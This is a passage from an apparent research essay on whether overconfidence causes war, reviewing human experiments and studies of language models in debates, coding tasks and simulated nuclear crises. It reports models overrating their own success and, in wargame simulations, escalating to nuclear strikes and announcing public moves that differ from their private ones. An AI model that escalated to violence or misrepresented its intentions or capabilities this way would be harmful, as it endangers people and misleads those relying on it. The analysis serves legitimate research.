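Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used a game where one side was about to become stronger and found no significant difference in how often conflict broke out with and without private information. More fighting might have been expected with private information, since it is supposed to be one source of mutual optimism.

The results of *Rationalist Experiments on War* don't refute the claim that biased beliefs cause fighting, because the players could not overestimate their chance of winning. According to the instructions in the paper's supplement, two countries bargained over 10 points. A war in the first stage gave each country 5 points, and a war in the second gave the stronger country 7 and the weaker one 3. Both countries also lost points to the costs of war. The division of points did not depend on chance, and everyone knew it in advance.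 Only the opponent's cost was secret.

The design also limited how much secrecy could affect the decision to fight. In one version, the stronger country could raise its demand in the second stage, so a weaker country with a cost of 2 could expect only 1 point if it waited but could get 3 by fighting at once. It had good reason to fight whether or not it knew its opponent's cost.

In the other version, the stronger country had to keep to its first demand. It knew only that its opponent's cost could be anything from 0 to 4, so it might ask for too much. If its own cost was 2, it would do best on average by demanding 6 or 7 points. But every player's cost is 2 on the screens reproduced in the supplement, and an opponent with that cost would get at least as much by accepting either demand as by fighting. If players had followed their interests, secrecy would have caused no wars in this version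 either.

Quek's players also could not mislead each other about their costs, whereas Fearon expected states to try. In *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) studied what people claim about their ability when they have a reason to mislead a rival.

Experimenters gave 464 people in Amsterdam a reasoning test, asked each of them to estimate their chance of being in the top two of a group of four, and paid them more for accurate estimates. The true chances must average 50 percent, but when nobody else could see the estimates, they averaged 63 percent.

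In another version, a rival saw a player's stated confidence and then decided whether to compete with the player on test scores. The winner got €10, but if the rival stayed out, the rival got a smaller guaranteed payment and the player got the €10. Men whose answers a rival would see stated 73 percent confidence on average, compared with 65 percent for men whose answers stayed private. Women's answers did not rise significantly. When Charness and colleagues changed the payments so that players gained if a rival entered, both sexes understated their confidence, with men stating 53 percent and women 51 percent.

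Under the payment rule, a man who believed his chance was 65 percent but exaggerated it to 73 would lose only about 6 cents on average, while scaring off an equally able rival would gain him €5. Rivals seem to have taken the statements seriously. When staying out paid €5.50, 23 of 25 rivals competed if their own stated confidence was at least as high as the other player's, but only 4 of 23 competed if it was lower.

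Commanders can therefore state a win probability to influence the enemy. A commander who privately believes the chance of victory is 60 percent may announce 90 percent, hoping that the enemy will back down. Adding up both sides' public claims would then exaggerate how far apart their beliefs are.

Asking people in private may not fully solve this problem. The male rivals also gave high answers, averaging 76 percent, although nobody would see them. Charness and colleagues suggest that men are used to situations where looking confident helps, and do it out of habit even when it cannot help. The prospect of competing might also have raised their real confidence. The experiment recorded only what people stated, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

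### From a failed bargain to an attack

Refusing a deal over money resembles going to war in that both sides end up with less to share, but the French and Swiss players had nothing to gain by force. Their confidence affected what they thought they deserved, while in the bargaining model of war, confidence affects what a side expects to win. These beliefs can differ, since a government may be certain that a province is rightfully its own and still know that it would lose a war over it.

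The lawsuit is closer to war, because a student who refused to settle went on to a contest that she might win or lose, and an all-or-nothing ruling is much like a war for the whole of a disputed territory. But going to court cost the other student only 30 cents in legal fees, apart from the judge's ruling. Neither side could gain an advantage by striking first, and neither had to fear a surprise attack, as players did in the button game.

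Two people can also fail to agree without choosing to, if each waits for the other to give way until time runs out, whereas attacking means choosing to harm someone. A player who would lose 30 percent of a prize out of pride might still be unwilling to take her partner's money by force, so confidence would have less effect on attacks than on bargaining. But if striking first made winning more likely, a confident player might attack before any bargaining had begun. Soldà and colleagues' design could test this with one change: letting players who have seen their ball fight for the whole prize at a cost, with the player who scored better on the quiz more likely to win.

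## Whether language models overestimate their chances of winning

A language model can compete against an exact copy of itself, which no human player can do. Prasad and Nguyen used this in 2025, when they had ten leading models debate policy questions. In each debate, one model argued for a proposal and another against it over three rounds. After each round, each model privately rated its own chance of winning from 0 to 100.

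Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' true chances always add up to 100 percent. If their ratings average more than 50 percent over many debates, the models are overconfident, and we can tell this without knowing who won. A strong model may be right to give itself 80 percent against a weak one, but the weak one should then give itself 20. This holds even when each side has private information. In the dice game, Alice was right to rate her chances high when she rolled a five, but she should rate them low when she rolls a two, so her estimates would average out over many rolls.

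### The debates

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In the first, different models debated each other, and their average estimate of their own chances of winning rose from 72.9 percent at the start to 83.3 percent at the end.

The increase in confidence is a separate mistake. A speech that improves one side's chances worsens the other's by the same amount, so any good reason for one model to become more confident is an equally good reason for its opponent to become less confident. Average confidence should have stayed the same, or moved towards 50 as the models corrected their first impressions.

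Prasad and Nguyen report that both sides put their chances at 75 percent or more in 61.7 percent of these debates. They give the same figure for the share of all 240 debates in which both sides were above 50 percent. Both could be right, since 37 out of 60 and 148 out of 240 both round to 61.7 percent, but the exact match is odd and one of them may be an error. Either way, the averages are better evidence, because unbiased estimates can add up to more than 100 percent on a single occasion, as Alice and Bob's did. Two ratings of 75 percent are therefore not a logical impossibility, as Prasad and Nguyen claim they are.

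A model debating a different model might also rate itself too highly simply because it has little information about its opponent and underestimates it. In the second condition, Prasad and Nguyen removed this possibility by having each model debate a copy of itself. The average rating was lower than before, but it still started at 64.1 percent and rose to 75.2 percent.

Two copies of the same model have the same abilities and training, and by the end of the debate they have received the same speeches. Apart from its own private reasoning, neither has much information that the other lacks. One side of the question may be easier to argue, but both copies can take that into account, so if one puts its chance of winning at 60 percent, the other should put its own at 40. Ratings that add up to 128 percent, and later to 150, are therefore hard to explain except as bias.

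In the third condition, Prasad and Nguyen told both copies that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent. In the fourth, the copies could see each other's ratings, and their confidence also rose during the debate. The table gives the averages for the first three conditions.

| Who debated | Rating at the start | Rating at the end | Two final ratings added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 167% |
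| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 150% |
| Copies told their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 114% |

If two states held beliefs like these, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, they could settle only if their estimated chances of winning added up to no more than 120 percent. The estimates of copies that did not know the odds added up to more than that at the start, while the estimates of copies that knew the odds still added up to less at the end. No debate in this third condition ended with both copies above 75 percent.

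The starting figure of 50.0 percent shows little, because the models only had to repeat a number they had just been given. Their later ratings are more interesting, because they rose by 7 points, compared with 11 for copies that were not told the odds. Giving models the odds removed the initial excess, but about two-thirds of the later increase remained. Researchers who use known odds to distinguish overconfidence from aggression therefore need to check that a model's ratings still match those odds after several moves.

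Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, was an exception. Its copies were too pessimistic, starting their debates with average ratings below 50 percent. The other nine models must therefore have started at more than 65 percent on average. If the 60 debates were split equally among the ten models, Gemini took part in only six, which is too few to say much about a single model. Still, the exception suggests that overconfidence is not an unavoidable result of how language models work.

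### How human debaters compare

Prasad and Nguyen compare the models with American university debaters, who gave themselves a 65 percent chance of winning on average. They take this figure from *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, which compared debaters' predictions with the results of their rounds. The students were about as confident as models were at the start of a debate against a copy of themselves, and less confident than models facing a different model.

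The students' estimates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points around an average of 65. No estimate could be more than 35 points above that average, so with a spread this large, some students must have put their chances below 30 percent. Many debaters were therefore not optimistic.

*A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* found that debaters stay overconfident as they gain experience, but that their predictions become more accurate. This is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose a novice has an even chance of winning each of two debates and predicts 95 percent for one and 35 percent for the other. Her average prediction is 65 percent, 15 points too high. A veteran with the same chances who predicts 70 and 60 percent is also 15 points too high on average, but each of her predictions is closer to the true chance.

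The study tested a theory that confidence helps people perform well, which makes some overconfidence worth having despite the bad decisions it leads to. The results fit the theory, although a bias can also persist because people rarely get clear feedback about it. The theory might explain why two debaters both overrate their chances, but their estimates still cannot both be right, because confidence cannot raise both sides' chances of winning the same debate.

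Another explanation is that people focus too much on themselves when they judge their chances. In *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, Windschitl, Rose and colleagues (2008) attribute people's optimism about easy competitions, and their pessimism about hard ones, to giving too little weight to how the same conditions affect their rivals. This focus is partly reasonable, because people know less about their rivals than about themselves.

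Something similar could explain the debates. Language models can easily write persuasive speeches, and a model may give too little weight to its opponent's ability to do the same. If so, the bias might reverse in a contest that is hard for both copies, such as a debate in a language they handle poorly. The 2025 debates would then be a poor guide to how the same models would rate their chances in a difficult war. A model told that it is facing a copy also lacks the excuse that people have, of knowing less about their opponents than about themselves, because its information about its own abilities applies equally to its opponent.

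### Ratings with nothing at stake

The models received no reward for accurate ratings. A model that rates its chances at 75 percent may just be producing a number that a confident debater would give, without any belief that would affect what it does. The ratings would then be poor evidence of whether it would choose to fight.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models act on the probabilities they state. Each model played a software contractor offered nine jobs in sequence. For each job, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for correct code and lost a dollar for incorrect code. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so a model that accepted every job would break even on average.

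Each model mostly accepted offers when it put its chance of success above a certain level and declined them otherwise. Barkan and colleagues concluded that a rational, somewhat risk-averse person would have made roughly the same decisions if those estimates had been right. But the estimates were too high, so the models took on work they could not do.

This is useful evidence that the models' estimates are meaningful, but it has weaknesses. The dollars were imaginary. The models also had to write their estimate and their decision on the same line, so a model that had just written "90%" may have accepted the offer to be consistent. Barkan and colleagues then chose the cutoff that best fitted each model's decisions, so a model that accepts nearly every offer would probably show a good fit. A stronger test would ask for the estimate in one conversation and the decision in another.

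The models also learned from their failures to different degrees. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions and made almost no profit. By the fifth offer, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. Its estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate. It still overestimated its chances of success, but its choices were so loss-averse that a small drop in its estimates was enough to make it decline many more offers. No model's estimates became fully accurate, even after it had seen its own failures.

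### A side to defend

Prasad and Nguyen also told each model which side to argue. In Andreoni and Madoff's mock lawsuit, students who played a brother and sister formed very different views of the same case, and arguing an assigned side may have swayed the models in the same way. If so, their ratings might result from defending a position rather than from a general tendency to overrate themselves.

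In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) measured how much this affects human debaters. They surveyed 473 people from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and debaters have 15 minutes to prepare. Before and after each debate, they asked the debaters how likely one side was to win most of the debates on the same question in other rooms, and paid them more for accurate answers. Because sides were assigned at random, any average difference between the answers of debaters on opposing sides must have come from the side they were on.

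Just before the debate, debaters arguing for a proposal rated that side's chance of winning 6 percentage points higher than those arguing against it did. After an hour of debate, the gap was about 8 points. The two groups' confidence in their own sides therefore added up to about 106 percent before the debate and 108 percent after it, much less than the 128 and 150 percent for copies of the same language model.

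The two results are not directly comparable, because Schwardmann and colleagues deliberately left out each debater's own debate to measure confidence in the side rather than in the debater's ability to win. Debaters' opinions of their own skill would add to that confidence, and could explain why the American students rated themselves so much higher. Language models may also persuade themselves more easily than people do. But if they are like people in this respect, having a side to defend explains only a small part of their overconfidence.

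Schwardmann and colleagues also found that offering 50 euros for accuracy instead of 5 did not significantly reduce the gap. This suggests that at least part of the bias in unpaid ratings would remain if something were at stake.

Part of the effect arose because the debaters spent more effort on arguments for their own side and did not allow for this when they judged which side was stronger. After the debate, they could list more arguments for the other side than before, but the gap in confidence remained. A language model that has just written several paragraphs in favour of a proposal may make the same mistake.

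Models with no side to defend can behave quite differently. In *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026), two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, discussed about 10,000 questions on cause and effect. One model answered first, and the other looked for mistakes. If they disagreed, each could defend its answer or change it. Discussion raised accuracy from 78 to 87 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 84 to 89 percent for Qwen3.

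Vamosi and Forkert even told the first model to be more sure of itself, because in early trials the models had doubted their answers and taken too long. So models do not always stick to their answers when another model disagrees. But these models had nothing to win and did not estimate their chances, so we can't tell from the study how much lower the debaters' ratings would have been if they had been free to concede.

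One way to test whether the overconfidence comes from taking part would be to show the transcript of a self-debate to a third copy of the model that has no side. If its estimate of each debater's chance of winning were about 50 percent, while the debaters' own estimates were 75 percent, the overconfidence would have to come from taking part. The bias would still matter in a conflict, because a model that acts for a government or an army also has a side.

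### Newer models and longer tasks

The models in the 2025 debates date from early that year or before. Later studies have asked newer models to predict whether they would succeed at programming and other computer tasks. These tasks have no opponent, so the studies measure whether models overestimate what they can do, not whether they overplace themselves. Moore and Healy found that people often do one without the other.

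In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success at 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did, although most gave higher chances to the tasks they went on to solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

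Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models a set of 499 longer software problems. Each model could take up to 70 actions, such as running a program or editing a file, and estimated its chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

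This resembles the rise in confidence during the debates, but here the models had no side to defend and no opponent. They were also instructed that the accuracy of their estimates mattered more than solving the problem. The Sonnet models' confidence still rose when they were going to fail, though more slowly than the quick rise when they were going to succeed.

One possible explanation is that the models judge how well their own work is going and not how it is likely to end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) distinguishes between the two when it defines what an agent's confidence should predict. At each step *t*, the agent has seen a history *h* of everything it has done and how its surroundings have responded. Its confidence *c* should satisfy

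*c* ≈ *P*(success at the end | *h*)

which means that it should match the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Earlier work had asked for the chance that the current step was correct. A model can get many steps right and still fail, just as a debater can make three good speeches and lose to someone who made three better ones. In a self-debate, where both copies have read the same speeches, the two values of *c* should add up to 1 after every round.

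Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time had predicted a 77 percent success rate. The agents' estimates before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than their estimates when reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. This is another sign that seeing more of its own work does not necessarily help a model judge it.

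The agents' estimates were most accurate when Kaddour and colleagues asked them to look for bugs. A debater could likewise look for the weakest points in its own case before rating its chances. That might lower the ratings, but it could also make a model too pessimistic. Researchers would therefore need to check that the total of the two sides' ratings moved closer to 100 percent, not just that it fell.

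*Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on two sets of tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. Before starting each task, the models read a description of it and estimated their chance of completing it. All of them were overconfident on both sets. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The gaps were larger for two much smaller models, at 22 and 24 points for Tmax-9B and 38 and 41 points for Qwen3.5-9B. The models gave lower estimates for the harder set, but their success rates fell by more.

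So the bias has shrunk in some models but has not disappeared. The rate of decline is hard to estimate because these studies used different tasks, and a model can look less overconfident because its tasks were easier for it. For example, a model that predicts a 90 percent success rate is 50 points too high on tasks where it succeeds 40 percent of the time, but only 5 points too high on tasks where it succeeds 85 percent of the time.

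We also can't tell from these results whether newer models would still overrate their chances against an equal opponent. If overestimation can occur without overplacement in models, as it can in people, a model could be far too hopeful about completing a difficult task and still expect to lose a contest over who does it better. Researchers could find out by repeating the self-debates with newer models.

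### Debaters who could not settle

The debaters in the 2025 study had to debate regardless of what they wrote about their chances, and they could not agree to share the win. The study therefore shows mutual optimism, but not that it makes models fight. In simulated crises, by contrast, models can choose whether to attack.

A small change to the debates would give the models a similar choice. Researchers could offer a prize for winning, charge both sides a fee for debating, and ask each copy for the smallest guaranteed share of the prize it would accept instead of debating. If the fee were a tenth of the prize, a copy that aimed only to maximize its average return and rated its chances at 64 percent would ask for 54 percent of the prize. Two such copies would ask for 108 percent in total, so no split could satisfy both and they would have to debate.

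But the contractors in the study by Barkan and colleagues disliked risk, which could prevent some fights. Suppose each copy would give up another tenth of the prize to avoid the gamble. Each would then accept 44 percent, and the two could settle with 12 percent to spare. By the end of a debate, when their ratings had reached 75 percent, each would want at least 55 percent, so they could no longer agree. Models like these might settle before a conflict began but be unable to stop one already under way.

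## How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries and let them choose between restraint and attack. The models attack often in some of these simulations and hardly ever in others. Testing whether overconfidence causes these attacks would require asking a model to estimate its chance of winning just before it chooses, and nobody seems to have done this. But some experiments record related beliefs, such as a model's prediction of its opponent's next move, and others include attacks that optimism about winning cannot explain.

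### The first wargames

Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran an early simulation that others have since built on, described in Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Copies of one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues scored each action's hostility, from −2 for opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at first, moving to more hostile actions. The escalation was sometimes sudden and followed no clear pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

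The game did not measure whether a country had achieved its goals, which Elbaum and Panter list as a limitation. Because the game did not define winning, a model's estimate of its chance of winning could not be too high or too low, so the escalation is not evidence of overconfidence about winning.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that the framing of the scenario had a large effect on them. The models may have acted more aggressively because they rated their chances more highly than the experts did, or because they were readier to fight at the same odds.

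### Turning escalation down

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model escalate less. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model whose makers had done little to train it to avoid harmful answers. In some runs they lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In others they kept the temperature at 1 and added a short passage to its instructions. They ran each version ten times.

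| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Model writes about balancing its goals against the risk of a bad response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

None of these changes gave a country a better army or new information about its enemies' strength. The effect of temperature is the most informative, because at a low temperature a model nearly always takes the option it was already most likely to choose. Lowering the temperature cut Mistral's score by almost half, which suggests that much of the escalation came from options the model picked only occasionally. If the attacks had reflected a firm judgment that attacking was best, less randomness should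 have made them more regular. Some of the escalation was more persistent, since the average score still reached 6.7 on the last day at the lowest temperature.

The instructions are harder to interpret. Asking a model to write about de-escalation hints at the answer the user wants, so Mistral may have produced that answer without changing its estimate of what an attack would achieve. The request to balance goals against risks leaves the choice more open. It could have worked by raising the model's estimate of how strongly its enemies would respond, but Elbaum and Panter did not ask for that estimate before and after the request. They also tested only one model, and a larger one might respond differently.

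Other work has also found that models' decisions depend on how researchers set up a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording the description of a crisis, or running it again, changed what models decided. In the three English-language scenarios in Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. They generally took more risks when the scenario presented their options as losses, but seldom extreme risks. Payne thought the earlier warnings about escalation were too simple, but his next study gave them much more support.

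### A nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through a series of crises. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other had the larger army.

Both players moved at the same time, and each turn had three stages. A model first assessed the situation, including its opponent's honesty and its own forecasting ability. It then predicted the opponent's next move and rated its confidence as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced a move publicly and chose a move privately, and the two could differ. It also had to explain how its choice fitted its forecast.

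The models picked from 30 moves, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each move a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words. The country that made the more extreme move generally gained territory, and gained more when the gap between the two moves was larger. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Moves at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed them one to three steps higher.

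Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list of moves. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their original positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made models unable to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is the scoring, under which a country that conceded while its opponent stood firm would lose territory. The models could see how the territory had shifted after every turn. The game also gave the two sides no way to divide the territory and stop, so it cannot show models turning down a deal that both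 sides should have preferred to war, the kind of refusal Fearon set out to explain.

### Forecasts of the opponent

Payne compared each forecast with the move the opponent actually made.

| Model | Average size of error | Average direction of error | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 6 points too high | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 43 points too low | 11% |
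| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 55 points too high | 8% |

Payne concludes that the models were generally good forecasters, but the escalation scale used to score their forecasts has uneven steps. A formal diplomatic protest is worth 3 points, a border incursion 50, all-out conventional war 100, and threatening to destroy cities 850. Payne counts a forecast as accurate if it is within 50 points, so a model that predicted a protest would be counted as accurate even if its opponent made a border incursion. Near the top of the scale, a one-step error can be 100 points or more. GPT-5.2's fairly small average error may partly reflect how many quiet turns it played.

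GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint from opponents than they showed, which Payne calls an optimism bias. This optimism is about what an opponent will do, so a model could have it and still expect to lose. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the least warlike of the three models, though it should have been the most warlike if the bias made models attack. Its most extreme move in a typical game was to deploy nuclear weapons near the front, while Claude's was to threaten cities.

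Gemini made the opposite mistake, forecasting more hostility than it met, and Payne suggests that this may explain its forceful responses. If so, it resembled the players in the button game who attacked because they expected an attack. But Claude's forecasts had almost no bias, and it escalated more consistently than the other two models. With only three models, any link between their forecasting errors and their attacks could be a coincidence.

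### What deadlines did

In nine of the games, the scenario set no deadline, though play was limited to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won. Against other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

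In one game, two countries were competing for mineral deposits and GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. An accurate but very pessimistic estimate can lead to such a decision without any overconfidence. For example, a country might be sure to lose if it holds back and think a strike has a 10 percent chance of saving it. If a failed strike would leave it no worse off than the defeat it already expects, striking is the better choice.

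The games with deadlines also used different stories, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the deadline itself. One story told both countries that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Another warned of a foreign plot to overthrow the government and added that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the stories.

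All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always under a deadline. In two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear move and an accident escalated it. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario about striking first, after writing that it was running out of time to act before the enemy did. The scenario had supplied that belief about the enemy's intentions.

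### Misjudgements before an attack

Payne also describes games in which a model misread its opponent shortly before disaster. In one game, Claude led by 3.98 points on the second-to-last turn and wrote that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". It predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won outright. In this case the losing side escalated, and the complacent side was the victim.

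Another game comes closer to mutual optimism. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took, and Gemini decided that the latest nuclear warning was a bluff and chose to "double down and call that bluff". GPT-5.2 then launched several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini stood firm because it had misjudged its opponent, much as B does when it makes a low offer to a strong A. We cannot tell whether Gemini would have backed down if it had predicted GPT-5.2's response more accurately, since no model made a concession in any game.

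When Claude played a copy of itself, it wrote that its analytical style "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics" and threatened the other side's cities on the same turn. This could mean that a model can recognise overconfidence without correcting it. But Payne's instructions asked for a self-assessment every turn, so Claude may have mentioned overconfidence because a thoughtful leader would be expected to.

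One copy in that game was losing by 3.95 points on the fifth turn. It recognised that it could not win with conventional forces, whereas the copies in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) both rated their chances above 50%. The losing copy escalated, and two turns later it had won.

These examples come from about 780,000 words of the models' reasoning, and Payne chose them because they were striking. A fairer test would use every turn and check whether a model's forecasts had been worse before the turns on which it escalated than before those on which it did not. Payne has put the full results online, so someone could run this test. We would still learn little about overconfidence, because none of the 90 items he describes recording each turn is an estimate of the chance of winning. The closest is a model's confidence in its forecast, but a model can be certain that its opponent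 will attack and just as certain that it will lose to that opponent.

### Attacks without a contest of strength

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game, in which the players' strength doesn't matter. Two copies of the same model each choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. Chupilkin told the models only how the outcomes ranked. From best to worst for each player, they are attacking while the other does nothing, both doing nothing, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacks. An attack doesn't lead to a battle that either side could win or lose, so the models can't overestimate their chances of winning.

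Chupilkin ran 320 games in four versions. In the basic version, the models did not know how many rounds there would be, although he always stopped at ten. In the other versions, he added a third player, told the models there would be exactly ten rounds, or let them send public messages. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games. The rates for each model, worked out from the differences he reports, vary widely around that average.

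| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Within a single round, attacking is better whatever the other player does. The only reason to hold back is that more peaceful rounds may follow. Suppose a lone attack is worth 3 points, a round of peace 2, a mutual attack 1 and being attacked 0, and points add up over the game. If *r* is the chance that the other player will stay peaceful throughout, attacking at once is worth 3*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 2*r*, on average. Staying peaceful for *n* rounds is worth 2*nr*. Peace is better if *r* is above one half with two rounds to play, or above about 6 percent with ten. Attacks in this game therefore depend on a model's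 estimates of how long peace will last and how likely the other player is to stay peaceful.

Knowing which round is last undermines that trust. No rounds follow the tenth, so both players should attack in it. Since they will fight in the tenth round anyway, holding back in the ninth gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and Gemini and GPT-5 both wrote out this reasoning in their private notes. Sixty of the 80 games with a known end finished in the first round. Even Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game, had a war in all 20 of its games with a known end.

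Chupilkin's prompt did not specify whether the values added up from round to round. A model that interpreted the ranking as applying to the whole game would have had no reason to wait. Some of the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet might therefore come from how they interpreted the rules rather than how much they trusted each other.

Adding a third player made war more likely partly because one more player could start it. If each player had been as likely to attack as in the basic game, and had acted independently of the others, the war rate would have risen from 65 percent to about 71. It rose to 81.3 percent, so individual players must also have become more likely to attack. In their notes, models facing two other players gave more weight to the danger that one of them would strike first.

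Nearly all the wars began in the first round. First-round wars fell from 51 in the basic version to 33 in the version with messages, which accounts for the whole difference between the two. Chupilkin believes that messages reduced war by letting the players signal their intentions and build trust, but players could not read each other's messages until the second round. They may have held back in the first round because they expected to be able to talk, or because the mention of communication made the game sound more cooperative. Messages may have helped to preserve peace afterwards, although peace hardly ever broke down in the basic game either.

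The models that attacked usually gave pre-emption or caution as their reason. GPT-5, for example, wrote that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst outcome. Chupilkin classed 28 percent of the notes from the basic game as precautionary or pre-emptive, and 51 percent as attempts to cooperate. These figures overstate how cooperative the models were, because a peaceful game produced 20 notes and a war in the first round produced only two. About five in six of the notes therefore came from the minority of games that stayed peaceful.

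As Chupilkin says, the models wrote the notes on request, and the notes may not reveal why the models attacked. The ranking gave them a motive besides fear, because a lone attack was the best outcome. In the button game, by contrast, nobody could gain money by attacking. Chupilkin could remove the motive of gain by ranking mutual peace first. If GPT-5 still attacked in almost every game, fear or aggression would be a more likely explanation.

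### The missing measurement

No published study appears to record both a language model's stated chance of winning and its choice between attacking and settling in the same game. New simulations come out often, so one may exist, but the best-known designs measure other things. For example, Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models and measured how often they chose civilian targets and how much harm to civilians they tolerated.

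*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) may come closest to the missing study. In its strategy game, two models try to destroy each other's base on a small map they can only partly see, and either can propose peace at any time. Fifteen models played 54 matches, and only one ended in an agreed peace. Ricci kept every move and message but does not describe asking the models how likely they were to win.

Their refusals are not evidence of overconfidence, because of how Ricci scored the game. A win earned 3 points, peace earned each side 1 and a loss earned nothing. If every match that continues produces a winner, refusing peace is worthwhile for any model with more than a one-in-three chance of winning. Two evenly matched players would average 1.5 points each by fighting, so both would be right to refuse. Fighting is not costly in Fearon's sense here, because the two sides earn 3 points in total by fighting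 and only 2 by making peace. Ricci's instructions also described peace only as a way to force a draw.

If peace earned each side 2 points, a model that maximized its expected score would refuse peace only if it estimated its chance of winning at more than two-thirds. If two such models both refused, their estimates would add up to more than 1.33. But a model that chose to fight whatever its odds would refuse too, so Ricci would also have to ask each model to estimate its chance of winning before it answered the offer.

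## Telling overconfidence apart from aggression

Suppose an agent can either attack a rival or accept a settlement worth 45 points. If it attacks, it loses 20 points whether or not the attack succeeds, and gains 100 if it does. If the attack has probability *p* of succeeding, attacking is worth 100*p* − 20 points on average. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average score, should attack only if this is more than 45, which requires *p* to be above 0.65.

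Two agents might both attack when their true chance of winning is 0.50, but for different reasons. One is overconfident. It puts its chance at 0.80, so it expects 60 points from fighting, and it settles when researchers tell it the true figure. The other knows that its chance is 0.50 and attacks anyway, although it can expect only 30 points from fighting. This agent is aggressive, because it attacks more than its own beliefs and the stated payoffs justify.

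An overconfident agent and an aggressive one look alike to anyone who sees only their attacks. An agent can also be both, and language models often choose differently when they replay the same game. Researchers therefore need to measure how often an agent attacks and how much that rate changes when its belief about its chances of winning changes.

### Splitting the attack rate

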